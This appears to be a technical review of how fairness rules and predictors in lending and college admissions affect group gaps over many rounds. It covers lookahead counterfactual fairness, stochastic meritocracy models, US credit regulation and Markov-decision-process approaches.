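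Two stable outcomes don't always exist. If the perfect cut-offs were 50 for group 0 and 30 for group 1, and admission were worth 0.7, the best cut-off would alternate between 30 and 50 every round. The condition printed in the paper would predict two stable outcomes here, but its upper and lower limits appear to be reversed. Liu, Wilson and colleagues found similar cycles in a model with several features when the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, as is usual in lending. The institution then keeps switching to the rule that best suits the less qualified group, which gives that group more reason to invest and the other group less.

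One remedy is to use a separate rule for each group. With cut-offs of 70 and 50, half of each group in the college example would become qualified. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that this works whenever some rule classifies each group perfectly. Otherwise, separate rules can keep a group's rate low if it starts low. This happened to group 1 when the lender judged unclear records by group. Under a shared rule, group 1 would have risen to 60% if group 0 had been the majority.

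Another remedy is to subsidise the cost of becoming qualified. In Hu and colleagues' model, subsidies for gaming can leave everyone but the institution worse off. Liu, Wilson and colleagues find that subsidies for real improvement raise the disadvantaged group's long-run rate, though they sometimes leave the advantaged group worse off. In the unclear-records example, a subsidy of 0.15 would make investing worthwhile for 55% of group 1 instead of 40%. The group's rate would pass the tipping point after two rounds, and the lender would start approving its applicants with unclear records. The rate would then rise to 60% even if the subsidy ended.

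### When people leave

A group can also shrink. Mouzannar and colleagues describe a model from a 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, in which people stay with a service or leave it depending on how well it works for them. If the service learns from its users, a small group supplies less data and so gets worse predictions, which drive more of its members away.

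In an invented example, 100 people from each group join a lender every round, and customers leave at a rate equal to the lender's error rate for their group. When both groups supply half the data, the error rate is 20% and each group stays at 500 customers. Now suppose group 0 has 510 customers and group 1 has 490. If each extra percentage point in a group's share of the data lowers its error rate by half a point, the difference in group size grows by 5% per round, from 20 customers to 21. If each point lowers the error rate by only 0.2 points, the difference shrinks by 10% per round. A lender that tracks only repayment rates among its current customers could miss these changes, so it should also track the size of each group.

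### Equal groups that drift apart

Each of these gaps began with a difference between the groups. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, ask whether chance alone can produce a gap. They model two identical groups of N people over many generations. Each person is either a high type or a low type, depending on their potential to succeed. A college has places for a fraction c of the whole population, where c is less than half.

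The college admits high types first. If it has too few places for them, it divides the places between the groups in proportion to their numbers of high types. If places are left over, it divides them in proportion to the groups' numbers of low types. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that admits high types first, fills every place, and admits each type at the same rate in both groups. The rule satisfies equalized odds in every round.

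People who attend college are high types in the next generation with probability p. High types who don't attend remain high types with a much smaller probability q, and low types who don't attend remain low types.

In an example with 100 people per group, 60 places and p = 90%, group 0 starts with 40 high types and group 1 with 14. The college admits all 54 and has six places left, of which 2.5 go to group 0 and 3.5 to group 1 on average. Group 0 now has 42.5 students, of whom 38.2 become high types, and group 1 has 17.5, of whom 15.8 do. The gap falls from 26 points to 22.4. It shrinks because some students don't become high types, which frees places for low types, and the group that is behind has more low types.

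On average, both groups end up with a share cp of high types, which is 27% here. Near that point, the gap multiplies each generation by

(1 − c)p / (1 − cp)

which is 0.86 when p is 90% and 0.93 when p is 95%. A more effective college therefore makes an existing gap last longer. In simulations that started with 90% high types in one group and 10% in the other, the time until the gap fell to one point increased almost sevenfold as p rose from 70% to 96%. The value of q made little difference.

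Pokharel and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the waiting time. To be sure with probability 1 − ω that a gap of size Δ has fallen to η or less, it is enough to wait

T = ⌈ log[(ω − F) / (Δ/η − F)] / log p ⌉ − 1

generations, where F = [c(1 − p) + (1 − c)q(1 − q)/p] / [Nη²(1 − p)] and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The population must be large enough for F to be smaller than ω. With 65,000 people per group, c = 30%, p = 90% and q = 40%, the limit for reducing a gap of 80 points to 5 with 95% probability is 57 generations. Following the average path takes 18, which is still 450 years if a generation lasts 25.

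After the gap reaches zero, chance variation in how many students succeed reopens it before the average tendency brings the groups back together. Combining the model's formulas for these two effects gives a typical gap of about 4.6 points with 100 people per group, but only about half a point with 10,000. When the college had places for only 10% of the population, Pokharel and colleagues found that with groups of ten, the largest gap in 100 generations was close to the maximum possible, with nearly all high types in one group. With groups of 100, it was about half the maximum. Chance alone therefore matters little in national university admissions, but it can matter a lot in promotions within a firm or in a fellowship with a handful of places.

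### A small network advantage

Pokharel and colleagues then add an advantage for whichever group has more high types. Each member of that group who misses out on college gets an extra chance ε of being a high type in the next generation. This might happen because people hire or recommend members of their own group. Neither group starts with the advantage, but chance soon puts one ahead.

The gap then never closes on average. With c = 30%, p = 90% and q = 0, solving their equations gives:

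| Extra chance ε | High types in the leading group | High types in the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 0 |
| 1 point | 29.9% | 24.8% | 5.1 |
| 3 points | 35.4% | 20.5% | 15.0 |
| 15 points | 60.0% | 0% | 60.0 |

An advantage of one point produces a lasting gap about five times as large. At 15 points, the leading group takes every college place. Pokharel and colleagues derive the general threshold for this total exclusion:

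ε = 2c(1 − p) / (1 − 2c)

With places for only 10% of the population, the threshold falls to 2.5 points, so scarcity makes a network advantage much more damaging.

These figures assume that the same group stays ahead. With 1,000 people per group, chance typically moves the gap by about 1.5 points, so a lead of 5.1 points is fairly secure. With 100 people per group, chance moves the gap by nearly as much as the lead, and the groups might occasionally switch places. A larger advantage would make switches rarer.

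The result also held in a simulation with continuous abilities instead of two types and 500 people per group. College raised a student's ability by 1.0 on average. When members of the leading group who did not get into college gained an average of 0.06, that group took about 60% of the places in the long run. When they gained 0.24 or more, it often took over 70%. More places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

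Pokharel and colleagues did not test these results on real populations, and some of their assumptions favour lasting gaps. For example, in the basic model, low types who miss out on college can never rise unless their group is ahead. Still, the model shows that a chance difference between groups can become permanent even when the selection rule treats both groups identically in every round, so a lender or college cannot assume that equality will last once it is reached.

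### When gaps close, persist or widen

| Conditions | Group gap in the long run | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups respond identically, and there is one stable fixed point | Closes without a fairness rule | Mouzannar and colleagues |
| Several stable fixed points, but both groups start on the same side of every tipping point | Closes, possibly at a low rate for both | Mouzannar and colleagues |
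| The institution equalises selection by refusing qualified people in the group that is ahead | Closes under the stated conditions, possibly with fewer qualified people | Mouzannar and colleagues |
| Each group has its own rule, which classifies it perfectly, and both face the same costs | Closes | Liu, Wilson and colleagues |
| Identical groups compete for scarce places, with no network advantage | Closes on average, but chance keeps reopening it | Pokharel and colleagues |
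| The groups start on opposite sides of a tipping point | Persists, and may grow from a small difference | Coate and Loury; Mouzannar and colleagues |
| One rule covers groups whose qualified members have different features | Often persists, or alternates between the groups | Liu, Wilson and colleagues |
| The leading group gains a network advantage | Persists, and grows larger when places are scarce | Pokharel and colleagues |
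| The groups respond differently, approval gives a leg-up, and the lender equalises approvals | Persists, but is usually smaller than with no rule | Zhang and colleagues |
| The groups respond differently, approval reduces motivation, and the lender equalises approvals | Usually wider than with no rule | Zhang and colleagues |
| The institution equalises selection by accepting unqualified people, and acceptance harms them | Can widen even if it would have closed with no rule | Mouzannar and colleagues |
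| Poor predictions drive away members of the smaller group | Widens in group size if predictions depend strongly on each group's share of the data | Hashimoto and colleagues |

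## Training a predictor that narrows the counterfactual gap, and deploying it again

A lender can also choose a predictor for its effect on the counterfactual gap. A counterfactually fair (CF) predictor usually cannot close the gap, because it gives twins the same score and so the same reason to improve. Zuo and colleagues designed a predictor that gives the worse-off twin a stronger reason to improve, so that lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) holds after both have responded.

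### Deriving the predictor

The design starts from a linear causal model:

- X = α ⊙ U_X + βA
- Y = wᵀX + γU_Y

Each feature in X equals its own unobserved factor times a weight in α, plus a shift β that depends on the group. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features, plus a factor U_Y that the features do not reveal. In this model, the gap c between twins is the same for everyone.

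People follow the gradient of their score with step size η, as in the earlier response model. The predictor is

Ŷ = p1Y̌² + p2Y̌ + p3 + h(U)

Here Y̌ is the current outcome of the person's twin, which the lender calculates from the causal model. The other terms are the numbers p1, p2 and p3, and any function h of the unobserved factors. We can work out the response in four steps.

1. The lender calculates the twin's outcome from the person's own factors. If Dana improves one of them, the figure for her twin rises by as much as her own outcome does.
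2. Each unit of Y̌ raises the score by 2p1Y̌ + p2, so people with a more successful twin have more reason to improve.
3. Their response to this incentive changes their own outcome by η(‖w⊙α‖² + γ²)(2p1Y̌ + p2). The squares arise because a factor's weight affects both how much people change it and how much that change is worth.
4. The function h adds the same amount to both twins' outcomes, because they start with the same factors.

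Now define T = 1/(η(‖w⊙α‖² + γ²)) and q = 2p1/T. (The appendix to the paper uses T for the inverse of this quantity.) With k standing for everything that is the same for both twins, the new outcomes are

- person: Y + qY̌ + k
- twin: Y̌ + qY + k

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap after the response = (1 − q) × gap before it

Suppose Dana's outcome is 3 and her twin's is 5, with T equal to 1 and k equal to zero. If p1 is 0.5, then q is 1. Dana gains 5 and her twin gains 3, so both end at 8 and LCF holds. If p1 is 0.25, then q is 0.5. Dana ends at 5.5 and her twin at 6.5, which halves the gap.

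Any p1 between 0 and T satisfies relaxed LCF, because q is then between 0 and 2. If p1 is between T/2 and T, the twin who was behind overtakes the other, but the new gap is still smaller than the old one.

### Different incentives for each group

It seems odd to score people on the square of someone else's outcome. The square is not essential, however, because h can cancel it. Let B be the part of the outcome that group membership does not affect. B is 5 for both twins. Dana's outcome is B − 2 and her twin's is B, so Y̌ is B for Dana and B − 2 for her twin. If h includes the term −p1B², the squares disappear and each group has a straight-line score:

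- Dana's group: sB + a constant
- her twin's group: (s − 4p1)B + another constant

In general, the two slopes differ by 2p1c, which equals qTc. The method therefore works by making the same improvement worth more points in the group that is behind. The employer in Somerstep et al. did something similar with different hiring weights, and the lender in Penn and Patty did it with different stakes.

The lender can choose s and both constants freely. The constants change people's scores but not their incentives, while s determines how the gap closes. With T = 1 and q = 1, the slopes must differ by 2. Slopes of 2 and 0 would satisfy LCF by raising Dana from 3 to 5 and leaving her twin at 5. Slopes of 0 and −2 would also satisfy it, by leaving Dana at 3 and lowering her twin to 3.

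Choosing the slopes for accuracy does not always prevent this kind of harm. One unit of B adds one unit to the outcome, so an accurate score would have a slope of 1 in both groups. If the groups are equally large and B varies equally in both, the most accurate permitted slopes are equally far above and below 1. With T = 1 these are 2 and 0. If people respond half as strongly, T is 2 and the slopes become 3 and −1. With a slope of −1, members of the group that is ahead could raise their scores by becoming less qualified. Dana would rise and her twin would fall, both to 4.5. A lender should therefore check that neither slope is negative before it deploys the predictor.

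### The training algorithm

Zuo and colleagues train the predictor in four steps:

1. Estimate α, β, w and γ from past records.
2. For each record, draw many possible sets of unobserved factors that fit the person's features and group, and calculate the twin's outcome for each set.
3. Set p1 to T/2, using the assumed step size η.
4. Choose p2, p3 and the parameters of h to minimise the average prediction error over all the draws.

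For relaxed LCF, the algorithm can also set p1 anywhere between 0 and T. This is risky because the last step optimizes only for accuracy. In the linear model, this moves p1 towards zero, where the gap barely shrinks. A lender that wants to halve the gap should instead fix p1 at T/4.

The formula for T also assumes that people can raise their scores by changing U_Y, the factor that the features do not reveal. They cannot do this if the lender's score depends only on features and group. In that case, the γ² term drops out of T, so p1 has to be larger. In Zuo and colleagues' main simulation, with 1,000 people, such a lender would remove 58% of the gap instead of all of it if it kept γ² in the formula.

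### Other causal models

Any strictly convex function of Y̌ (one whose slope keeps rising) can replace the squared term, provided its slope always rises by less than 2T per unit of Y̌. Such a replacement guarantees only relaxed LCF. When Zuo and colleagues used Y̌ to the power of 1.5 in their main simulation, the gap fell by 28%, from 1.296 to 0.930.

With more than two groups, each person has several twins, and the predictor uses the average of their outcomes, so the same p1 has a weaker effect. With m other groups, each gap is multiplied by 1 − q/m, so a lender with four groups would need to triple p1 to close every gap in one round.

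Zuo and colleagues also cover the multiplicative case, in which group membership multiplies the value of each factor by a1 or a2. A person in the first group gains a1 from improving a factor, but that improvement is weighted in the score at the twin's rate, a2. For the twin, the rates are reversed. The product a1a2 is the same for both, so a squared term can still close the gap exactly if a1 and a2 have the same sign. In the multiplicative simulation described earlier, this predictor closed the gap completely, with a mean squared error of 1.07, compared with 1.40 for the CF predictor and 0.04 for the unconstrained one.

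The theorem for diminishing returns is weaker. It covers outcomes that depend on a single factor U plus a head start for one group, Y = f(U + u0(A)), where f is monotonic and strictly concave. The product of f and its slope must also be non-negative, rise with the outcome, and rise no faster than some rate M. The predictor p1Y̌² + p2 + h(U) then satisfies relaxed LCF if p1 is positive and at most 1/(ηM), and h rises with U whenever the outcome does. These conditions are restrictive enough that the logarithmic equation from the one-round calculations, Y = log(U + A), meets them only while U + A is between 1 and about 2.7.

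In the simulation of this case, the gap after the response was 0.12, compared with 1.08 under the unconstrained predictor. But the mean squared error was 5.3, compared with 0.01 for the unconstrained predictor and 0.33 for the CF predictor. The error is large because the twin who is behind always gets the higher score. Twins share the same U, so h gives them the same number of points, and p1Y̌² gives more to the twin whose counterpart is doing better. In the linear model, the term p2Y̌ can correct this order, but the predictor for diminishing returns has no such term, so a lender could not use its scores to judge who will repay.

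### Closing only the unfair part of the gap

For path-dependent LCF, the predictor has the same form, but Y̌ is the outcome of a hypothetical person who differs only along the unfair paths. In the earlier example, Dana's credit score is 20 points lower because of unfairly low pay and 10 points lower because of seasonal work, a reason the lender accepts. With q = 1, the predictor closes the 20-point gap between Dana and the better-paid hypothetical Dana.

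The effect on the full gap between Dana and her counterfactual twin is less welcome. If the twin's credit score is B, Dana's is B − 30. Dana's predictor uses B − 10, because it removes only the pay penalty. The twin's predictor uses B − 20, because it adds only the pay penalty. Dana therefore gains 10 points more than her twin, and the full gap falls from 30 to 20, not to the 10 points that the lender accepted. Zuo and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formula:

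full gap after = (1 − q) × unfair part + (1 + q) × accepted part

If the accepted part is larger than the unfair part, the full gap grows. A lender that uses this version should therefore also report the full gap.

### Results on simulated and real records

Zuo and colleagues compared their predictor with an unconstrained predictor and a CF predictor on three main datasets. The first two were the main simulation and the 21,791 law-school records, with sex as the group attribute. The third came from a public loan-prediction problem, with gender as the group attribute and loan amount as the outcome.

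| Data | Predictor | Mean squared error | Gap after the response | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Unconstrained | 0.036 | 1.296 | 0% |
| Simulated | CF | 0.520 | 1.296 | 0% |
| Simulated | LCF, q = 1 | 0.064 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Law school | Unconstrained | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0% |
| Law school | CF | 0.496 | 0.026 | 0% |
| Law school | LCF form, q = 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.013 | 50% |
| Law school | LCF, q = 1 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 100% |
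| Loans | Unconstrained | 13,520 | 11.75 | 3% |
| Loans | CF | 25,960 | 11.79 | 0% |
| Loans | LCF form, q = 0.5 | 26,460 | 5.90 | 50% |
| Loans | LCF, q = 1 | 27,330 | 0.00 | 100% |

All the responses were simulated, even in the experiments that used real student and borrower records. The simulation calculated those responses with the same equation that determined p1, so correct code was bound to produce reductions of 50% and 100%. The experiments confirm the algebra and measure the loss of accuracy on past records, but they are not evidence that real gaps would close.

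The assumed responses were also very strong. In the main simulation, outcomes ranged from 0 to 3.73 before the response, and the step size was 10. With the published parameters, a predictor that gave each feature its true weight would raise everyone's outcome by about 5.1, which is more than the range of starting outcomes.

The law-school gap was already tiny, so closing it would hardly change anyone's grades. Race was an ordinary feature in the model, so the experiment does not show how gaps by race would change. The errors also varied by about 0.05 between runs, too much to tell whether the LCF predictor was less accurate than the CF one.

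In the loan data, the outcome is the size of the loan. Closing this gap would give men and women with the same hidden financial status loans of the same size, but it would not show whether they could repay.

### The loss of accuracy

In the main simulation, the LCF predictor was much more accurate than the CF predictor. A CF predictor cannot account for the difference that group membership makes to the outcome. With two equally large groups, its best prediction is halfway between the twins' outcomes, which adds c²/4 to the mean squared error, where c is the gap between those outcomes. For a gap of 1.296, this adds 0.42, which is most of the CF predictor's error.

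*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves more generally that the smallest possible loss of accuracy from requiring CF depends only on how strongly the outcome depends on group membership. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a formula for the best CF predictor in its setting and shows that this predictor's extra error is no larger than a measure of the unfairness in the best unconstrained predictor.

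These limits do not apply to the LCF predictor, because it can give twins different scores. Its loss of accuracy comes from the difference in slopes. If the lender knows B, and the groups are equally large with equal variation in B, the smallest possible extra error is

(qTc/2)² × variance of B

With c = 2, T = 1, q = 1 and a variance of 0.25, closing the gap adds 0.25 to the error, compared with 1 for a CF predictor. The extra error depends heavily on how strongly people respond. In the main simulation, where the step size was 10, a small difference in incentives had a large effect, so the slopes had to differ by only about 0.15. With a step size of 1, they would have to differ by about 1.5, and the extra error would be 100 times as large.

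The error rose from 0.036 to 0.064, although a difference of 0.15 should add almost nothing to it. Most of this increase probably came from the random draws of U_Y. Treating these draws as the person's real value adds about 0.03 to a predictor's error.

The law-school result also overstates how much CF increases error. A gap of 0.026 should add at most 0.0002 to the error, but the CF predictor's error was 0.103 higher than the unconstrained predictor's. This is probably because the CF predictor used only an estimate of each student's knowledge, whereas the unconstrained one could use recorded grades and test scores.

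A predictor's errors on past records can be a misleading guide to its accuracy in practice. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that a CF predictor can be the most accurate in an unbiased population if the training data are biased in certain ways. Suppose a bank's records include all applicants from group 0 but only those from group 1 who have little saved. Group membership then predicts repayment in the records but might not do so among all applicants. If it does not, a predictor that ignores group membership would be less accurate on the records but more accurate among all applicants. This reasoning does not apply if the groups' outcomes really do differ, as they do in Zuo and colleagues' model.

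The reported errors also compare predictions with outcomes recorded before people responded to the predictor. If Dana's outcome rises from 3 to 5 because of her score, a prediction of 3 matches the old records but is now too low. The lender therefore has to update the predictor before using it again.

### Deploying the predictor again

Zuo and colleagues study a single deployment. The calculations below extend their linear model to several rounds and are not from their paper. They assume that improvements last and that h is linear. A linear h gives everyone the same incentive, so it still adds the same amount to both twins' outcomes after their factors have diverged.

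Dana starts at 3 and her twin at 5, T is 1 and q is 0.5. After one round they are at 5.5 and 6.5. To calculate the twin's outcome in the next round, the lender adds a gap to Dana's outcome, or subtracts it for someone in the other group. Write G for the actual gap and ĉ for the gap that the lender assumes. Dana gains half of her own outcome plus ĉ, and her twin gains half of the twin's outcome minus ĉ. For any q, this gives

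next gap = (1 + q)G − 2qĉ

If the lender refits its causal model after each round and estimates the gap correctly, ĉ equals G. The gap is then multiplied by 1 − q every time, so after t rounds it is

c(1 − q)^t

If the lender keeps its first model, ĉ stays at c. The gap after t rounds is then

c(2 − (1 + q)^t)

The table sets k to zero. A negative gap means that Dana is ahead.

| Round | Dana and twin, model refitted | Gap | Dana and twin, first model kept | Gap |
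|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 5 | 2 | 3 and 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 and 6.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.75 and 9.25 | 0.5 | 9.25 and 8.75 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 13.38 and 13.63 | 0.25 | 14.88 and 12.13 | −2.75 |

With the first model, the lender keeps compensating Dana for a gap of 2 after the gap has shrunk to 1. She overtakes her twin in the second round, and by the third the gap is larger than at the start. A lender that recorded only the size of the gap would see 0.5 after the second round in both cases and would not notice the problem until the third.

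Aiming for perfect LCF (q = 1) makes the mistake worse. The gap closes completely in the first round, but if the lender deploys the same model again, Dana moves 4 ahead in the second round and 12 ahead in the third. If the lender refitted the model instead, the gap would stay at zero, and both groups would have the same incentives from then on.

When q is between 1 and 2, the twins change places every round but the gap still shrinks. When q is above 2, they still change places, but each refit widens the gap. With q = 2.5, the gap goes from 2 to −3, then 4.5, then −6.75, even though the lender measures it correctly each time. A lender that aimed for q = 1 would get q = 2.5 if people responded two and a half times as strongly as it assumed.

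Refitting can also go wrong because outcomes within each group are more spread out after the first round. If there is only one factor and the analyst assumes it varies as much as it did before, they will explain the wider spread by making α 1.5 times too large, which makes T less than half its true value. A lender that aims for q = 0.5 will then get only 0.22, and the gap will fall from 1 to 0.78 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, the analyst needs to carry each person's changed factors forward and keep α unchanged.

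New applicants cause another difficulty because they have not responded to any earlier score. Their gap is still 2, while the gap for returning applicants is 1. If there are equally many of each and the lender uses the average of 1.5, the gap falls to 1.5 for new applicants and to zero for returning applicants. If the lender keeps using the average in later rounds, returning applicants from group 1 can overtake their twins. The lender can avoid this by estimating the gap separately for each number of times people have applied.

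### Widening differences within each group

With a linear h, the predictor narrows the gap between twins but spreads out the members of each group. Suppose another applicant from group 1 starts at 1, which is 2 behind Dana. That applicant's twin has an outcome of 3, so the applicant gains 1.5 while Dana gains 2.5. The distance between the two applicants grows by a factor of 1 + q every round, from 2 to 3, then to 4.5 and 6.75, whether or not the lender refits its model.

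This happens because Y̌² rewards people more when their twins have higher outcomes, and people with high outcomes have twins with high outcomes. The two groups' averages move closer together, while the least qualified members of both groups fall further behind the most qualified.

Choosing h to cancel the square prevents this. Everyone in a group then has the same incentive and gains the same amount, so distances within the group do not change. This choice also makes an outdated model less harmful. If the lender keeps its first model, the gap falls by qc each round, going from 2 to 1, 0, −1 and −2. The lender still overshoots, but the error grows steadily instead of accelerating. In their main simulation experiments, Zuo and colleagues used a linear h, which cannot cancel the square.

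### The legal problem of scoring people by group

The LCF predictor needs to know each applicant's group, both to calculate the twin's outcome and to apply the right slope. American credit law forbids this for most of the groups that fairness research studies. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it.

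Replacing group membership with a stand-in, such as a neighbourhood, would not solve the problem. Under the CFPB's commentary, a neutral criterion is also prohibited if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. CF predictors can have the same problem if the lender uses the group to recover the unobserved factors from the features.

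Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. An LCF predictor fitted only for accuracy could break this condition, because if older applicants were the group behind, it would usually give them lower scores than younger applicants with the same B. The lender could fix this by adding a constant to every older applicant's score, which would make the predictor less accurate but leave incentives unchanged.

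Another possible route was a special purpose credit program, which lends to people whom the lender would probably reject or offer worse terms under its usual standards. Under the older version of the regulation, a for-profit lender could limit such a program to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The lender needed a written plan identifying whom the program would benefit. A lender might have used such a program to offer group 1 a loan with a steeper reward for improvement.

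That route is now much narrower. In April, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) added prohibitions and conditions for programs run by for-profit lenders. *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the change as prohibiting or restricting programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

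The same rule removed liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately without a legitimate justification. A lender therefore now faces less legal risk if its group-blind predictor widens a gap, but it still breaks the rules if it uses group membership to narrow the gap. Home loans are a partial exception, since the CFPB notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

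The law may change again. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued to overturn the new rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is the announcement of the case by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Even if they win, the ban on using race or sex in ordinary credit scoring will remain, because it is older than the new rule.

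### Narrowing the gap without using the group

In the linear model, a lender can also narrow the gap with a score that ignores group membership, though this alternative is not from Zuo and colleagues. It works if the features fully determine the outcome and each further improvement adds fewer points to the score than the last. People with lower outcomes then have a stronger incentive to improve, regardless of group.

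Suppose T is 1, and the lender calculates Y from the features and uses the score 4Y − 0.25Y². The slope is 4 − 0.5Y, which is 2.5 for Dana and 1.5 for her twin, so they reach 5.5 and 6.5, as they did in the first round of the LCF predictor with q = 0.5. If the lender uses the same score again, the gap falls to 0.5. The lender doesn't need to refit the score because it never depended on an estimate of the gap.

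The difference is within each group. The applicant who started at 1 has a slope of 3.5 and rises to 4.5, so the distance to Dana shrinks from 2 to 1. The score shrinks every difference between people, including differences unrelated to group membership. Some lenders would welcome that, but others would object that it gives their best applicants little reason to improve. Above an outcome of 8, the slope is negative, so the lender would have to change the score before anyone reached that level. The curve also makes the score less accurate, because the true relationship is a straight line.

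Such a score does not use race or sex, but a lender that adopted it specifically to help one group might still have to defend its intentions under the CFPB's commentary on proxies. The lender would have a stronger defense if it could show that it wanted to reward improvement among all applicants with low scores.

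## Learning decision rules for the long run

Zuo and colleagues designed their predictor for a single round, so a lender that keeps using it has to refit it as the gap changes. A lender can instead look for one rule that has acceptable effects over many rounds. Researchers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- the state, which describes the applicants at the start of a round, for example by their credit scores
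- the action, here approval or refusal
- the transition, which gives the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the action
- the reward, here the lender's profit from the round

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest total reward, usually giving later rounds slightly less weight.

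Suppose applicants with a low score have a 60% chance of repaying a loan, and those with a high score have a 90% chance. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 2. A loan to an applicant with a low score has an expected profit of −0.2, so a lender that considers only the current round refuses it. But if repaying moves the borrower to a high score, where the next loan has an expected profit of 0.7, the two rounds together are worth −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.22. A lender that plans ahead therefore approves the loan even without a fairness rule.

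A fairness constraint can apply at different points in this process:

- On each decision: in every round, equally qualified applicants, or a person and their counterfactual twin, must have the same chance of approval.
- On the final state: the groups must end up with the same scores or approval rates, however the lender treats them on the way.
- On the path: the constraint limits how group membership influences a later decision through earlier ones, or how much each group gains along the way.

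### Constraining the path to a later decision

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, constrain how group membership affects decisions over time. In their causal graph, group membership affects people's features in the first round, and in each round the features affect the decision, which changes the features for the next round, up to a chosen round t*. To measure the long-term effect, the lender draws first-round features from each group in turn but gives the predictor the same group label both times, then simulates every round and compares the approval rates in round t*. The lender can exclude from this effect any paths through features that are a legitimate basis for decisions and that lending does not change. A separate constraint limits the direct effect of the group label in each round.

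Hu and Zhang tested this on 5,000 simulated borrowers over five rounds. With their method, the long-term difference in approval rates was 0.2 percentage points by the last round. It was between 34 and 48 points under three predictors that ignored people's responses, including one trained for demographic parity and one for equal opportunity. But their method's accuracy was 69%, compared with 73% to 92% for those three. Hu and Zhang also gave it the true equations for how features change, which real lenders don't have.

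The constraint equalises only approval rates. In the simulation, financial status rose by 1.0 per round in one group and 0.2 in the other, apart from any effect of loans, so the groups' finances could diverge even as their approval rates converged.

### Why fairness penalties can fail under retraining

To train the predictor, Hu and Zhang replace the constraints with penalties that increase the loss when approval rates differ by more than the permitted amount. The algorithm then retrains the predictor on simulated responses until it is performatively stable. They prove that this converges if 2mc(t* − 1) stays below a limit set by the shape of the loss. Here t* is the number of rounds planned for, c measures how strongly decisions change features, and m is the largest possible distance between two people's features. Planning for more rounds makes the condition stricter, so c can be only a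 ninth as large with ten rounds as with two.

According to *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025), Jin and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard fairness penalties can fail when people respond to the model. They proposed other fairness mechanisms that work with repeated retraining.

An invented example shows one way a penalty can fail. Group 1's average score is 10 points lower than group 0's, and the penalty leads the lender to add half of the measured gap to group 1's scores. This leaves a gap of 5. But the added points lead to loans that some borrowers cannot repay, so the next measured gap is

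10 + 1.2 × points added

which is 16. The lender now adds 8 points, leaving a gap of 8. With further retraining, the remaining gap rises towards 12.5, which is larger than the 10 points the lender would have seen with no penalty. Each retraining halves the gap in the current data, so the penalty appears to work every time. A stronger penalty makes things worse. If the lender added 90% of the measured gap, both the correction and the remaining gap would grow without limit.

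### Aiming at a fair stable state

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) avoid retraining by looking for one fixed policy that leads to a fair stable state. They estimate the transition probabilities from past records, then search for the policy that best achieves a long-term goal, such as profit, while satisfying a fairness constraint in the stable state.

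A standard theorem about Markov chains guarantees that the population reaches the same stable state from any starting point if people can eventually get from any state to any other, and if their returns to a state aren't limited to fixed intervals. A lender that refused every low-score applicant in the earlier example would break the first condition, because nobody could leave the low state. Defaults would gradually move everyone into it.

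Suppose instead that the lender approves everyone with a high score and half of those with a low score. A default moves a high scorer down. Every repaid loan moves a low scorer up in group 0, but only two-thirds of repaid loans do in group 1, perhaps because credit bureaus record its members' payments less reliably. Each round, 30% of low scorers in group 0 and 20% in group 1 move up, while 10% of high scorers in both groups move down. The share with high scores settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% in group 0 and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 67% in group 1. If the lender approves 75% of low scorers in group 1 instead of half, the share with high scores in that group also settles at 75%.

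Rateike and colleagues point out that a one-off subsidy would not change where the groups settle. The table shows group 1 under the higher approval rate, with and without a subsidy that raises the group's starting share from 25% to 55%.

| Round | High scores without the subsidy | High scores with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 55% |
| 1 | 45% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 68% |
| 3 | 64% | 71% |
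| Long run | 75% | 75% |

The subsidy still matters to the people who would otherwise have spent those rounds with low scores. It can make a policy fairer in the short term while the population moves towards the long-term target.

Rateike and colleagues tested their method on American credit scores, with assumed transitions between scores. Their policy brought the difference in equal opportunity to the permitted level and kept it there, while making only slightly less profit than a profit-maximising predictor retrained every round. A predictor retrained every round for equal opportunity reached the same level of fairness by lending to everyone.

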